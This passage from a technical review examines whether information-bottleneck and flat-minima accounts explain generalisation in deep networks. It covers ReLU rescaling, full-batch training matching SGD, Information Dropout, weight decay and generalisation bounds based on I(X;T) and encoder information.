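Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, challenged the link between flatness and generalisation by rescaling ReLU units. One example is a network that computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and has to output 1 when x = 1, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the loss is zero and the curvatures add up to w₁² + w₂² = 2. At w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10 the network gives the same output for every input, but the curvatures add up to 100.01. The same rescaling can make any minimum of a ReLU network with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. If one instead measures flatness by the volume of the region with nearly the same loss, every minimum is infinitely flat.

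Dinh and colleagues accept that the flatter minima found by standard training tend to generalise better, but they conclude that common definitions of flatness cannot explain why.

Achille and Soatto reply that, under their proposition, flat minima have low information, but minima with low information need not be flat. A sharp minimum that generalises is therefore not a counterexample. The rescaling also does not change the information their formula assigns to each weight. In the example, the curvature for w₁ is w₂², so hw² equals 1 for both weights before and after. The bound in terms of total curvature still holds, but it becomes very loose because the product ‖w‖²‖H‖ rises from 4 to about 10,000. Low total curvature is therefore enough to show that information is low, but it is a poor measure of how much information there is.

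Achille and colleagues later added a stability condition, which requires that the final weights move little when the training set changes slightly. In their approximation, I(W;D) depends on how far the weights move relative to the width of the minimum. If a change in the data moves a weight by 0.1, this adds more to I(W;D) in a minimum of width 0.01 than in one of width 1. Rescaling a unit changes the movement and the width by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

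As an illustration, Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, replaced one training image, and trained it again with the same random seed. The two runs ended close together compared with the width of the minimum, which suggests that the network had not memorised that image. The researchers tested only one replaced image, and they accept that flatness or stability alone may not be enough to explain generalisation.

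Other researchers have looked for measures of sharpness that rescaling cannot change. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used two such measures to compare image networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima. The networks trained with these techniques often ended in sharper minima but generalised better. Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among networks trained without the techniques, but not among those trained with augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation.

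This makes flatness a weak explanation of why good training methods work. It also removes much of the indirect evidence for the information account, though it doesn't refute that account, because a sharper minimum can still have low information. If weight decay improves generalisation while making minima sharper, we cannot infer from the improvement that it acted through flatness.

### Matching SGD without randomness

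If the noise in SGD were essential, a network trained without it should generalise worse. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Full-batch training at first did much worse than SGD, and they then changed the procedure step by step.

| Training procedure | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
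|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times as many epochs and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty came from earlier theoretical work. Because SGD takes steps of finite size, it approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradients. Suppose that at some minimum one batch has a gradient of 1 and another has a gradient of −1. The full gradient is zero, but the penalty is positive. The penalty therefore favours weights that suit each batch over weights that are a compromise between batches. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty explicitly and computed it on fixed blocks of 32 images.

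These runs still used random augmentation of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% accuracy, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

Chaudhari and Soatto's entropy term vanishes as the batch approaches the whole dataset. These networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, so a network does not need that term to generalise well, at least on this task. Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient didn't reproduce the benefit of SGD. One kind of noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and another raised it only to 79.25%.

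The result is weaker evidence against the idea that SGD favours flat minima. The modified full-batch networks also ended in flatter regions than the original ones, and their penalty imitates an effect of small batches. A solution that suits every block of images should also move little when one removes a few images, which is the stability that Achille and colleagues require. Small batches may therefore reduce I(W;D) for reasons other than their randomness. Geiping and colleagues compared accuracy and the shape of the loss, not information, so their experiments do not test this.

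### What would follow for I(X;T)

SGD can lower I(W;D) without lowering I(X;T). The weights are fixed after training, so the exact I(X;T) of a tanh network is at its maximum regardless of the batches used to train it. SGD noise cannot serve as the noise in the bounds that link weights to activations, because it changes the weights only during training, and every new input passes through the same final weights.

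Achille and Soatto suggested that the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw in 2017 happens because SGD reduces the information in the weights. If so, training without random batches should produce less compression, but Saxe and colleagues found that it produced about as much.

Lower Fisher information may reduce the effective information, but only under the approximations described earlier. Effective information is the information that remains after a hypothetical perturbation of the weights.

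Some evidence also concerns usable information, meaning what a decoder can extract from the activations. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* reports that SGD with a high learning rate and small batches plays an important role in learning minimal sufficient representations. This fits the claim that noisy training makes networks ignore irrelevant detail. But the representations are minimal in usable information, so the result does not imply a low exact I(X;T). The full-batch experiments suggest that small batches may also have this effect for reasons other than their randomness.

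If SGD lowers I(W;D), it could help a network generalise without compressing any of its layers, because Xu and Raginsky's bound on the generalisation gap depends on I(W;D) and not on I(X;T).

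## Are dropout and weight decay penalties on I(X;T)?

SGD's noise stops when training ends, so it cannot blur a layer's information about a new input. Dropout adds noise to the activations, which makes it a more natural candidate for a penalty on I(X;T). Weight decay adds no noise and penalises the size of the weights, so it can affect I(X;T) only through the effect of smaller weights on the activations.

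### From dropout to the bottleneck objective

Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, changed dropout so that training approximately minimises the bottleneck objective H(Y|T) + βI(X;T). In every kind of dropout, a layer computes an activation f(x) for each unit and multiplies it by a random number ε, so T = ε·f(x). In the standard kind, with a drop rate of 50%, ε is either 0 or 2. In Information Dropout, ln ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x). The network computes α(x) from the input and training adjusts it, so a unit can be noisy for one image and precise for another. (In the earlier formula for noisy weights, α was the variance of ln ε. Here it is the standard deviation.)

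I(X;T) is the average divergence between the distribution of T for one input and the distribution of T over all inputs. Achille and Soatto replaced the distribution over all inputs with a fixed prior, as they later did for the weights, and treated the units as independent. The penalty for a ReLU unit then follows in four steps.

1. On a logarithmic scale the noise is additive, ln T = ln f(x) + ln ε. For a given input, ln T is Gaussian with mean ln f(x) and standard deviation α(x).
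2. The prior is flat on the same scale, with an extra lump of probability q at zero because ReLU units often output exactly zero. A flat prior suits a ReLU network because multiplying all its weights and activations by a constant leaves the final result unchanged.
3. As in the cost formula for noisy weights, the divergence is a constant minus the Gaussian's entropy, which here gives −ln α(x) + constant. The size of f(x) drops out, since it only shifts the Gaussian along a flat scale.
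4. If f(x) = 0, then T = 0 whatever the noise, and the cost is −ln q.

Up to a constant, the loss for each example is the cross-entropy plus β times the sum of −ln α(x) over the units. At α = 0.7, the noise typically doubles or halves a unit's activation, and −ln α is 0.36 nats. At α = 0.1, the noise changes the activation by about 10%, and −ln α is 2.30 nats. Lowering a unit's α from 0.7 to 0.1 therefore reduces the total loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than 1.95β.

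In their experiments, Achille and Soatto also divided the penalty by the number of training images. With 50,000 images and β = 1, the more precise setting adds 0.00004 nats to the penalty for one unit. If all 24,576 units in the first dropout layer of their CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, this would add about 1 nat per image.

The published loss for ReLU (equation 6) has both signs reversed. It adds ln p(y|T) and β ln α(x), so minimising it as printed would reward wrong predictions and noiseless activations. The text next to it describes the penalty correctly. The Softplus formula contains μ² where it should have (ln f(x) − μ)², because its prior is a Gaussian on the logarithmic scale with mean μ, so the penalty should depend on how far ln f(x) lies from μ.

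The average cost is an upper bound on I(X;T) if the prior is a proper distribution. With the best prior that treats the units as independent, the average cost equals I(X;T) plus the total correlation between the units, so the penalty also discourages units from duplicating each other. The flat prior is not a proper distribution, so for ReLU the bound holds only up to an unknown constant, as it did for the weights.

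The penalty also keeps falling as α grows. Achille and Soatto found that too much noise led to poor generalisation, so they kept α below 0.7. At that limit the variance of ε is about 1, the same as for standard dropout at a rate of 50%.

### What Information Dropout did

Achille and Soatto trained networks with three hidden layers of various widths on MNIST. Information Dropout gave a lower error than standard dropout, especially in the smaller networks. It also gave a lower error than log-normal noise of the same variance that did not adapt to the input. This comparison matters most because it separates the effect of learning the noise level from the effect of adding noise. On CIFAR-10, they used an all-convolutional network with various numbers of filters, and Information Dropout did as well as standard dropout or better. They suggest that standard dropout wastes capacity in a small network,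 while a learned noise level lets the relevant information through.

In a CIFAR-10 network with a quarter of the usual filters, raising the penalty weight β lowered the test error and the total correlation, until the penalty blocked too much information and the error rose sharply.

Two further experiments concerned nuisances. In the first, each image contained one MNIST digit and 21 distracting fragments. With a small β, the dropout layers let through information about both the digit and the fragments. With a larger β, they blocked information about the fragments in layers whose units covered enough of the image to tell a fragment from a digit. The penalty at each position was then enough to locate the digit.

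In the second, Achille and Soatto placed MNIST digits over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then trained another network to read the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the digit became harder to read, and the photographs became easier to classify until β was too large.

This is good evidence that the penalty does what the theory predicts. However, the second network read the representation with the noise included, so the test can't show how much of the digit the first network had stopped encoding and how much the noise hid. For the photographs, they reported results with and without the noise.

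### What standard dropout lacks

Like Information Dropout, standard dropout injects noise, but it does not penalise information. If the noise level is fixed, −ln α is constant and its gradient is zero. Training can then increase the information in the activations without penalty, for example by spreading the same information over many units.

If a tanh unit gives a different output for each of the 4,096 patterns in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, 50% dropout makes its output T zero half the time and leaves it identifying the pattern the other half, so I(X;T) falls from 12 bits to 6. In a layer of ten such units, dropout removes all ten only once in 1,024 cases, so the layer's I(X;T) is 11.99 bits.

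Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that with continuous inputs and the usual activation functions, I(X;T) is still infinite under binary dropout. There is always some chance that no unit is dropped, in which case T carries infinitely many bits about the input, so the average is infinite too. For binary noise of any other distribution, I(X;T) is also infinite unless the noise always cuts the layer off from the input, in which case it is zero.

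Gaussian dropout instead uses continuous noise. Its ε is Gaussian with mean 1 and a fixed variance, and it blurs the later digits of every activation. Adilova and colleagues proved that I(X;T) is then finite for ReLU networks if the inputs and their probability density are bounded. The main difficulty in the proof is that the noise is proportional to the activation and vanishes at zero, so the information can be infinite if activations come extremely close to zero too often. The conditions on the inputs rule this out. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU.

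Noise proportional to the activation also removes the rescaling problem, because the signal and the noise grow together.

A finite I(X;T) is not necessarily small. In 2023, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer estimated I(X;T) during training in a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST, and in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all with Gaussian dropout. Their estimates clearly fell in all three networks, while estimates from binning did not. But I(X;T) was often orders of magnitude larger than I(T;Y), which they said makes a connection between compression and generalisation questionable.

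They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with Information Dropout and found that a larger β gave a lower I(X;T), as expected. At β = 20, the test error was 5% higher and the training error 10% higher. In a smaller version of the network, I(X;T) rose during training instead of falling, and ended at about the same level as in the full-sized network. So β seems to set the final value of I(X;T), and whether I(X;T) rises or falls to that value depends on the size of the network.

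The 2026 study trained image and text classifiers with Gaussian dropout, including a small BERT model that classified news articles. It kept the dropout noise fixed and used an extra penalty to vary how tightly the activations clustered by class. On the training data, the rank correlation between the estimated I(X;T) and accuracy was only −0.17, and I(X;T) was almost uncorrelated with the generalisation gap. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to the choice of estimator.

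Engineers usually also switch dropout off after training. The network then adds no noise, so its exact I(X;T) is infinite or at its maximum, as in any deterministic network. Standard dropout is therefore not a penalty on I(X;T), during training or afterwards. Information Dropout is one, at least up to a constant, while its noise is on. The success of standard dropout is weak evidence for the bottleneck theory, because Information Dropout needs two ingredients that standard dropout lacks.

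### The trouble with the log-uniform prior

This theory uses the flat prior on a logarithmic scale for the activations in Information Dropout and for the weights in the later bound on I(W;D). Kingma, Salimans and Welling introduced it for weights in 2015, in a Bayesian account of Gaussian dropout. A Bayesian posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the data, and then divided by the total over all settings. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that this total is generally infinite for the flat prior, so no posterior exists.

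The problem arises near zero. There are infinitely many tenfold ranges of weight sizes there, and the prior gives each the same probability. As a weight approaches zero, the likelihood usually approaches some positive value, because a network missing one weight can still assign some probability to the correct labels. Infinitely many ranges therefore contribute about the same amount, and their sum diverges.

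Limiting the weights to a finite range gives a proper posterior but doesn't solve the problem. Hron and colleagues considered a model with one weight w that predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and a single observation with x = 1 and label 1. If the size of w can range from 0.001 to 1,000, their formula gives a posterior mean of about 72. If it can range from 0.000001 to 1,000,000, the mean is about 36,000, so the result depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of limits.

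The training objective still works. Hron and colleagues proved that the divergence from this prior increases with the size of a weight relative to its noise, so it is a sensible penalty that favours small, noisy weights. But they concluded that neither Bayesian arguments nor related arguments about message length can explain the objective's success. They describe it as penalised maximum likelihood, with a penalty of any chosen strength.

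This weakens the theoretical case for Achille and Soatto's formulas more than their practical use, because β was always adjustable and the missing constant does not affect training. But the log-uniform prior is not defensible as a belief about weights. Achille and colleagues cite these pitfalls in their 2019 paper.

Hron and colleagues found another problem with binary dropout. The Bayesian account treats the random weights that dropout produces as an approximation to the posterior. Binary noise gives positive probability to a few exact values, each of which has zero probability under a continuous posterior, so the divergence between the two is undefined and gives no finite penalty.

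### Weight decay as part of a coding cost

The link between weight decay and information comes from another choice of prior. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation λ, and one stores a trained weight w with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Achille and colleagues use this choice to connect the information in the weights with the Fisher information. The divergence, which is the cost of storing the weight, is

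½ [w²/λ² + s²/λ² − ln(s²/λ²) − 1].

Summing the first term over all the weights gives ‖w‖²/2λ², which has the form of the L2 penalty. Weight decay is therefore one term of a penalty on the information in the weights. With 50,000 training images and β = 1, a common weight decay of 0.0005 corresponds to a prior with λ = 0.2.

The rest of the cost concerns precision, which weight decay ignores. For λ = 1, the formula gives the following values in nats.

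| Weight w | Noise s | L2 term | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 4.50 | 6.31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.62 |

Shrinking the weight from 3 to 1 at the same precision reduces the total by 4 nats. Storing it ten times more precisely adds 2.3 nats and leaves the L2 term unchanged. In the last row, the weight is half as large as in the second, and so is the noise, as it would have to be if a later layer doubled the signal to compensate. The L2 term falls but the total rises, so minimising the L2 penalty alone can increase the total.

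The connection also depends on the prior. Under the log-uniform prior, the penalty on a weight with multiplicative noise depends only on the relative size of the noise, so shrinking the weight does not reduce it. Kingma and his co-authors chose that prior because it has this property. Either penalty is only an upper bound on I(W;D), and I(W;D) is zero for an untrained network, however large its L2 penalty.

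### What smaller weights do to the activations

None of these terms is I(X;T). Weight decay can still lower the measured value of I(X;T), most easily by shrinking weights in a way that doesn't change the network's predictions. As in the earlier rescaling example, halving a weight lowers the information measured under a fixed assumed noise, but the next layer can compensate by doubling its own weights.

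With tanh units, weight decay can instead raise the measured information. In the one-unit model of Saxe and colleagues, the binned information fell as the weight grew large and pushed the unit towards the flat ends of tanh, which weight decay can prevent.

Showing that weight decay does more than shrink the activations requires measures that ignore scale. Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the size of the activations and found late compression in small ReLU networks with weight decay. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. A unit's output depends only on the sign of its input, so shrinking the weights and biases does not directly change it. I(X;T) is also finite without assumed noise or bins.

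They trained 375 such networks on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without weight decay. Estimating the entropy of a binary layer reliably takes many samples, so they measured only narrow layers, with up to seven units for the small task and ten for the others. In a large majority of the experiments, I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its highest value. More weight decay often led to more compression, most clearly on the small task and CIFAR-10. But whether the compressed networks predicted better depended on the task, the architecture and the weight decay.

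*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for such compression. Late in training, a layer's activations for training examples of the same class tend to cluster around a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. Sakamoto and Sato add imaginary noise with a standard deviation of σ times the layer's largest output, so that scaling down all the layer's outputs doesn't change the measured information. They prove that I(X;T|Y), the information the layer carries about the input beyond the label, is then at most V/(2σ²), where V is the average within-class variance after dividing the activations by that largest output.

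With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.5 nats. With σ = 0.01 it is 50 nats, so the limit still depends on the assumed noise. In their analysis of gradient descent, the variance within classes on the training set shrinks over time, and shrinks faster with stronger weight decay. Weight decay could plausibly tighten clusters in this way, but that does not lower the exact I(X;T) of an ordinary network.

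### Where the benefit of weight decay comes from

Most image networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch mean from each unit's input and divides by the batch standard deviation. Halving all the weights into a unit also halves the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. An L2 penalty on these weights therefore does not restrict which functions the network can compute, yet weight decay still improves accuracy.

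*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) gives the explanation that most later work builds on. In a normalised layer, weight decay changes the scale of the weights, and with it the effective learning rate. Halving the length of the weights doubles the gradient, and the same step turns a vector of half the length twice as far, so the direction of the weights changes four times as fast. In general, the effective learning rate is proportional to η/‖w‖².

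Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested this with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, where weight decay raised the accuracy of SGD from 73.61% to 77.73%. Without weight decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold within 50 epochs. They trained a network without weight decay and, after each epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to the norm they had in the network with weight decay. The rescaling itself did not change the network's predictions, but it closed almost all of the accuracy gap. Adding weight decay to the last layer, which has no normalisation, closed the rest.

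The timing of weight decay matters too. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 and an all-convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Stopping weight decay after 100 epochs did no harm. Starting it after 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, although the loss function at the end of training was the same as with weight decay throughout.

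They also applied weight decay in windows of 50 epochs. A window starting at epoch 0 improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points over no weight decay, one starting at epoch 25 by 1.39 points, and one starting at epoch 50 by only 0.24. The network with the earliest window ended with larger weights than the one whose window started at epoch 25, but generalised better. We would expect the opposite if weight decay worked by making the final weights take fewer bits to store. The results were similar without batch normalisation, so the effective learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

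Golatkar and colleagues expected weight decay to lead to flatter minima, as the theory linking SGD to information in the weights suggests. Instead, it raised the Fisher information early in training. The peak value had a correlation of 0.92 with final accuracy, and the final value only 0.29. Part of the rise may be an effect of scale, since halving the weights of a normalised layer quadruples their Fisher information without changing any prediction. Even so, the result counts against the account, which two of the three researchers had proposed, that weight decay helps by lowering the information in the weights.

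D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, also separated the penalty from its side effects. They trained ResNet-18 networks with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same L2-penalised loss, but those trained with larger learning rates had lower test error. D'Angelo and colleagues think that weight decay keeps SGD noisy by stopping the training loss from reaching zero, and that this noise leads training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

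If they are right, weight decay could still lower I(W;D) indirectly, because less sensitive weights need less precision. None of these experiments measured I(W;D), so this remains untested.

Accounts based on overfitting are harder to apply to language models, which train on most of their text about once and so have hardly any generalisation gap to reduce. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay still helped these models by changing the effective learning rate, lowering the training loss and making low-precision arithmetic more stable.

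Weight decay is therefore not a penalty on I(X;T). It corresponds to one part of a possible penalty on I(W;D), but most of its measured benefit comes from how it changes the path of training. When it makes activations cluster, as in the binary networks, the compression is a side effect that may or may not accompany better predictions.

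## Does a small I(X;T) guarantee that a network generalises?

Some networks end up with compressed layers, but for the bottleneck to explain generalisation, a small I(X;T) must also lead to a small generalisation gap. Several theorems address this step, differing mainly in whether they allow the network to learn its encoder, the map from X to T, from the training set.

### Estimating information from a finite sample

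The earliest result is by Ohad Shamir, Sivan Sabato and Tishby, who asked in 2010 how well one can estimate mutual information from n examples. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019) explain it in their survey *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*. For a fixed encoder, the error of the estimate is at most of the order of

|T| log n / √n,

where |T| is the number of values that T can take. Apart from the logarithm, a representation with ten times as many values needs a hundred times as many examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky relied on this result in 2015 when they argued that compression helps generalisation. It also means that with limited data, the best β in the 1999 objective is finite. A larger β keeps more information about the label but spreads the examples over more values of T, so the estimates get worse.

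The result covers only discrete inputs and labels, and it concerns the error in estimating I(T;Y) rather than the gap between training and test error.

Another theorem from the same 2010 work holds for all encoders at once, including learned ones. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) restate it in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in I(T;Y) is at most

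C √(I(X;T) log(1/δ)) · log n / √n,

plus a term of the order of log n/√n. A small I(X;T) does make this bound smaller, but the constant C is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely input. For the 4,096 patterns in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, C is above 4,096. The number of examples needed grows with C², or about 17 million, which is 4,096 times the number of possible patterns. A learner with that many examples has seen every pattern thousands of times and could simply look up the labels. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that the theorem works because the sample contains almost every possible input. No image dataset comes close to that.

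### The input-compression bound

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a bound on the generalisation gap itself in a 2019 manuscript, which Shwartz-Ziv included in his thesis. In the form that Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) give in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, it is

generalisation gap ≤ √([2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)] / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set. The argument behind it counts functions.

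1. Take one classifier, chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its training error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²).
2. For a set of N classifiers, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most N times as large. Setting it equal to δ gives ε = √([ln N + ln(2/δ)]/2n).
3. A representation with I(X;T) bits sorts the inputs into about 2^I(X;T) cells. With two classes, each cell gets one of two labels, so N = 2^(2^I(X;T)).
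4. ln N is then 2^I(X;T) × ln 2, which is slightly less than the 2^I(X;T) in the formula.

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound takes the following values.

| I(X;T) in bits | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.57 |
| 17 | 1.14 (no guarantee) |

The slogan that one bit of compression is worth doubling the data comes from this formula. Compressing from 10 bits to 9 lowers the bound from 0.10 to 0.07, and so does increasing the dataset from 50,000 examples to 100,000. If the bound were correct, it would be a strong argument for the bottleneck, since a network could make up for a small dataset by compressing a little more.

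### A few bits can hide many values

Step 3 treats a representation with b bits as if it had 2ᵇ equally likely cells. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that this can fail badly, even for an encoder that does not depend on the data. Suppose T takes one common value 99% of the time, and otherwise one of about 5 × 10²⁷ equally likely rare values. The entropy of T is only 1 bit, because the rare values hardly ever occur, so step 3 gives two cells to label. But a learner can get the label of any rare value it has not seen wrong, so to guarantee an error below 0.5% it has to see at least half of them.

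The bound that they prove for binary classification has an extra factor in the exponent. If a fixed representation has entropy H, a gap above ε has probability at most δ as long as

n ≥ [2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε².

For H = 1 bit and a gap of 0.1, this bound requires about 10²⁰ examples, while the input-compression bound requires 285. The proof probably overestimates the number needed, but the exponential dependence on 1/ε cannot be avoided in general, because for some distributions no learner can succeed with fewer than 2^((H−1)/ε) examples. For H = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

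Tishby had argued that images avoid this problem because they consist of many parts, and a very long sequence almost always belongs to a set of roughly equally likely sequences. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues reply that this holds only in the limit of infinite length, where the entropy is also infinite and the bound is useless.

### An encoder that memorises

A deep network also learns its encoder from the training set, so the argument fails. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show this with an encoder that stores the training labels. A version of their example has a million equally likely inputs, half in each class, and 1,000 training examples.

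- For an input in the training set, the encoder outputs the label, 0 or 1.
- For any other input, it outputs 0.
- The rest of the network copies T as its prediction.

The training error is zero. On new inputs the network almost always outputs 0, so it gets about half of them wrong and the generalisation gap is about 0.5. But T is nearly constant, since it equals 1 for only about 500 of the million inputs, and I(X;T) is about 0.006 bits. The input-compression bound therefore gives a gap of at most 0.05, a tenth of the actual gap.

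The counting argument fails at step 2, which requires the set of classifiers to be fixed before the learner sees the data. Two fixed cells allow only four classifiers, but this learner could have chosen its cells to fit any labelling of its 1,000 examples.

The bottleneck objective doesn't rule out this memorising encoder either. On the training set, T equals Y, so T is sufficient and holds only the 1 bit that any sufficient representation needs. If one computes the information from the training data, as one must when the true distribution is unknown, the encoder is optimal.

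The Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels is a real example of small I(X;T) without generalisation. If T is the network's final decision, the counting argument for ten classes gives a generalisation gap below 0.02, but the actual gap was about 0.90. The last layer is an extreme choice for T, but the argument allows any layer.

The counterexample shows that no bound can depend on I(X;T) alone if the encoder is learned from the same data, though it does not show that networks with ordinary labels memorise in this way. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the encoder without labels or restricting which encoders the learner may use.

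### Adding the information in the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues take a different route and charge the network for what its encoder has learned about the training set. They begin with an encoder E that is independent of the training set D. In that case, they prove that the gap is at most

G₃ √([I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂] / n) + G₁ / √n,

where the G terms grow at most logarithmically with n. I(X;T|Y), the information beyond the label, equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). It can be zero for a sufficient representation, whereas I(X;T) cannot. For the eight binary strings, it is 2 bits for the copy of X and 0 for the first digit.

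The information now appears directly, not as an exponent, but G₃ can still grow exponentially with it. G₃ is a sum over the values of T of the loss at each value times the square root of that value's probability, up to a factor for the number of classes. If T has 2^I equally likely values and the network is wrong on all of them, the sum is 2^I × 2^(−I/2) = 2^(I/2). The bound is then roughly √(2^I × I/n), no better than before. If the network is right on almost all values, the sum is much smaller. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays constant if the contributions, sorted by size, fall off quickly enough.

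This theorem applies to a network that uses layers trained on other data. For example, someone may take an image network trained on a large public dataset, freeze its first layers, and train only the remaining ones on a small private dataset. Compression in the frozen layers can then support a guarantee that the network generalises.

For an encoder learned from D, their main theorem adds one quantity:

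gap ≤ G₃ √([(I(X;T|Y) + I(E;D)) ln 2 + G₂] / n) + G₁ / √n.

I(E;D) is the information that the encoder contains about the training set. If we describe the encoder by its weights, I(E;D) is I(W;D) restricted to the layers up to T. G₁ now also grows with the square root of I(E;D), and G₂ has additional terms. The proof extends the one for a fixed encoder.

1. Find a set of encoders that contains the trained one with high probability. It needs roughly 2^I(E;D) members, times a factor that the G terms absorb.
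2. Apply the earlier theorem to each of them, and allow each a correspondingly smaller probability of failure. This adds I(E;D) ln 2 under the square root.
3. Since the trained encoder is very likely in the set, the bound holds for it as well.

The memorising encoder no longer violates the bound. It identifies the roughly 500 training inputs with label 1 among 500,000 candidates, which takes about 5,700 bits. With 1,000 examples, this puts the right-hand side well above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

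The theorem assumes that inputs and encoders come from finite sets, as they do on a computer. For an ordinary network whose activations identify every input, the exact I(X;T|Y) would still be far too large to give a useful bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore allow binned activations and add 2C to the bound, where C is the most that binning can change the loss. Wider bins lower the information but raise C. The 2C term also removes the rescaling problem, because the bins have to shrink along with the activations to keep C the same.

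### Objections to the repaired bound

In *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) doubt that G₃ in this theorem stays bounded in general, because the condition on how quickly its contributions fall off may not hold. They also see no reason why I(E;D) should stay bounded as n grows, since both the dataset and the algorithm's output change with n.

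Their most interesting objection concerns G₂, which contains the entropies H(T|X,Y) and H(E|D). These measure the randomness of the encoder's output and of the training procedure. Adding them to the two information terms turns I(X;T|Y) into H(T|Y) and I(E;D) into H(E), so the bound depends on entropies. This makes no difference for a noiseless network trained with a fixed random seed, since both added terms are zero. But it matters for Achille and Soatto's approach, in which noise lowers the information in the weights and activations. In this bound, the added entropy terms cancel that reduction.

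### What the experiments found

Kawaguchi and colleagues also tested how well the terms of their theorem predict the generalisation gap. They first trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, with only 50 training points each. A constraint kept the estimated I(X;T) at about 1.5, roughly half its unconstrained value. They discarded 36 networks whose training accuracy was below 85%.

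Among the rest, the estimated I(X;T|Y) had a correlation of 0.38 with the gap in loss, and the information in the encoder had a correlation of only 0.02. Their sum had a correlation of 0.41 when the researchers rescaled the encoder term to the same average size as I(X;T|Y). Without rescaling, the larger encoder term dominated and the correlation was 0.02. The theorem adds the two terms without rescaling, so this experiment gives it little support.

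The larger experiment used 540 ResNets that varied in size, batch size and weight decay, each trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The researchers assumed Gaussian noise on the activations and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the weights. The table shows rank correlations with the gap between test and training performance.

| Quantity | Gap in loss | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), smallest over the layers | 0.70 | 0.54 |
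| I(X;T\|Y), average over the layers | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| I(W;D), whole network | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| I(X;T\|Y) + I(E;D), smallest over the layers | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Training loss | −0.81 | −0.72 |

The sum did best, as the theorem suggests, but only slightly better than the average I(X;T|Y). Its lead was much larger in ordinary linear correlation with the gap in loss, at 0.85 against 0.21. Training loss, which requires no information theory, did almost as well as the sum on both kinds of correlation. Networks that fitted their training data more closely had larger gaps.

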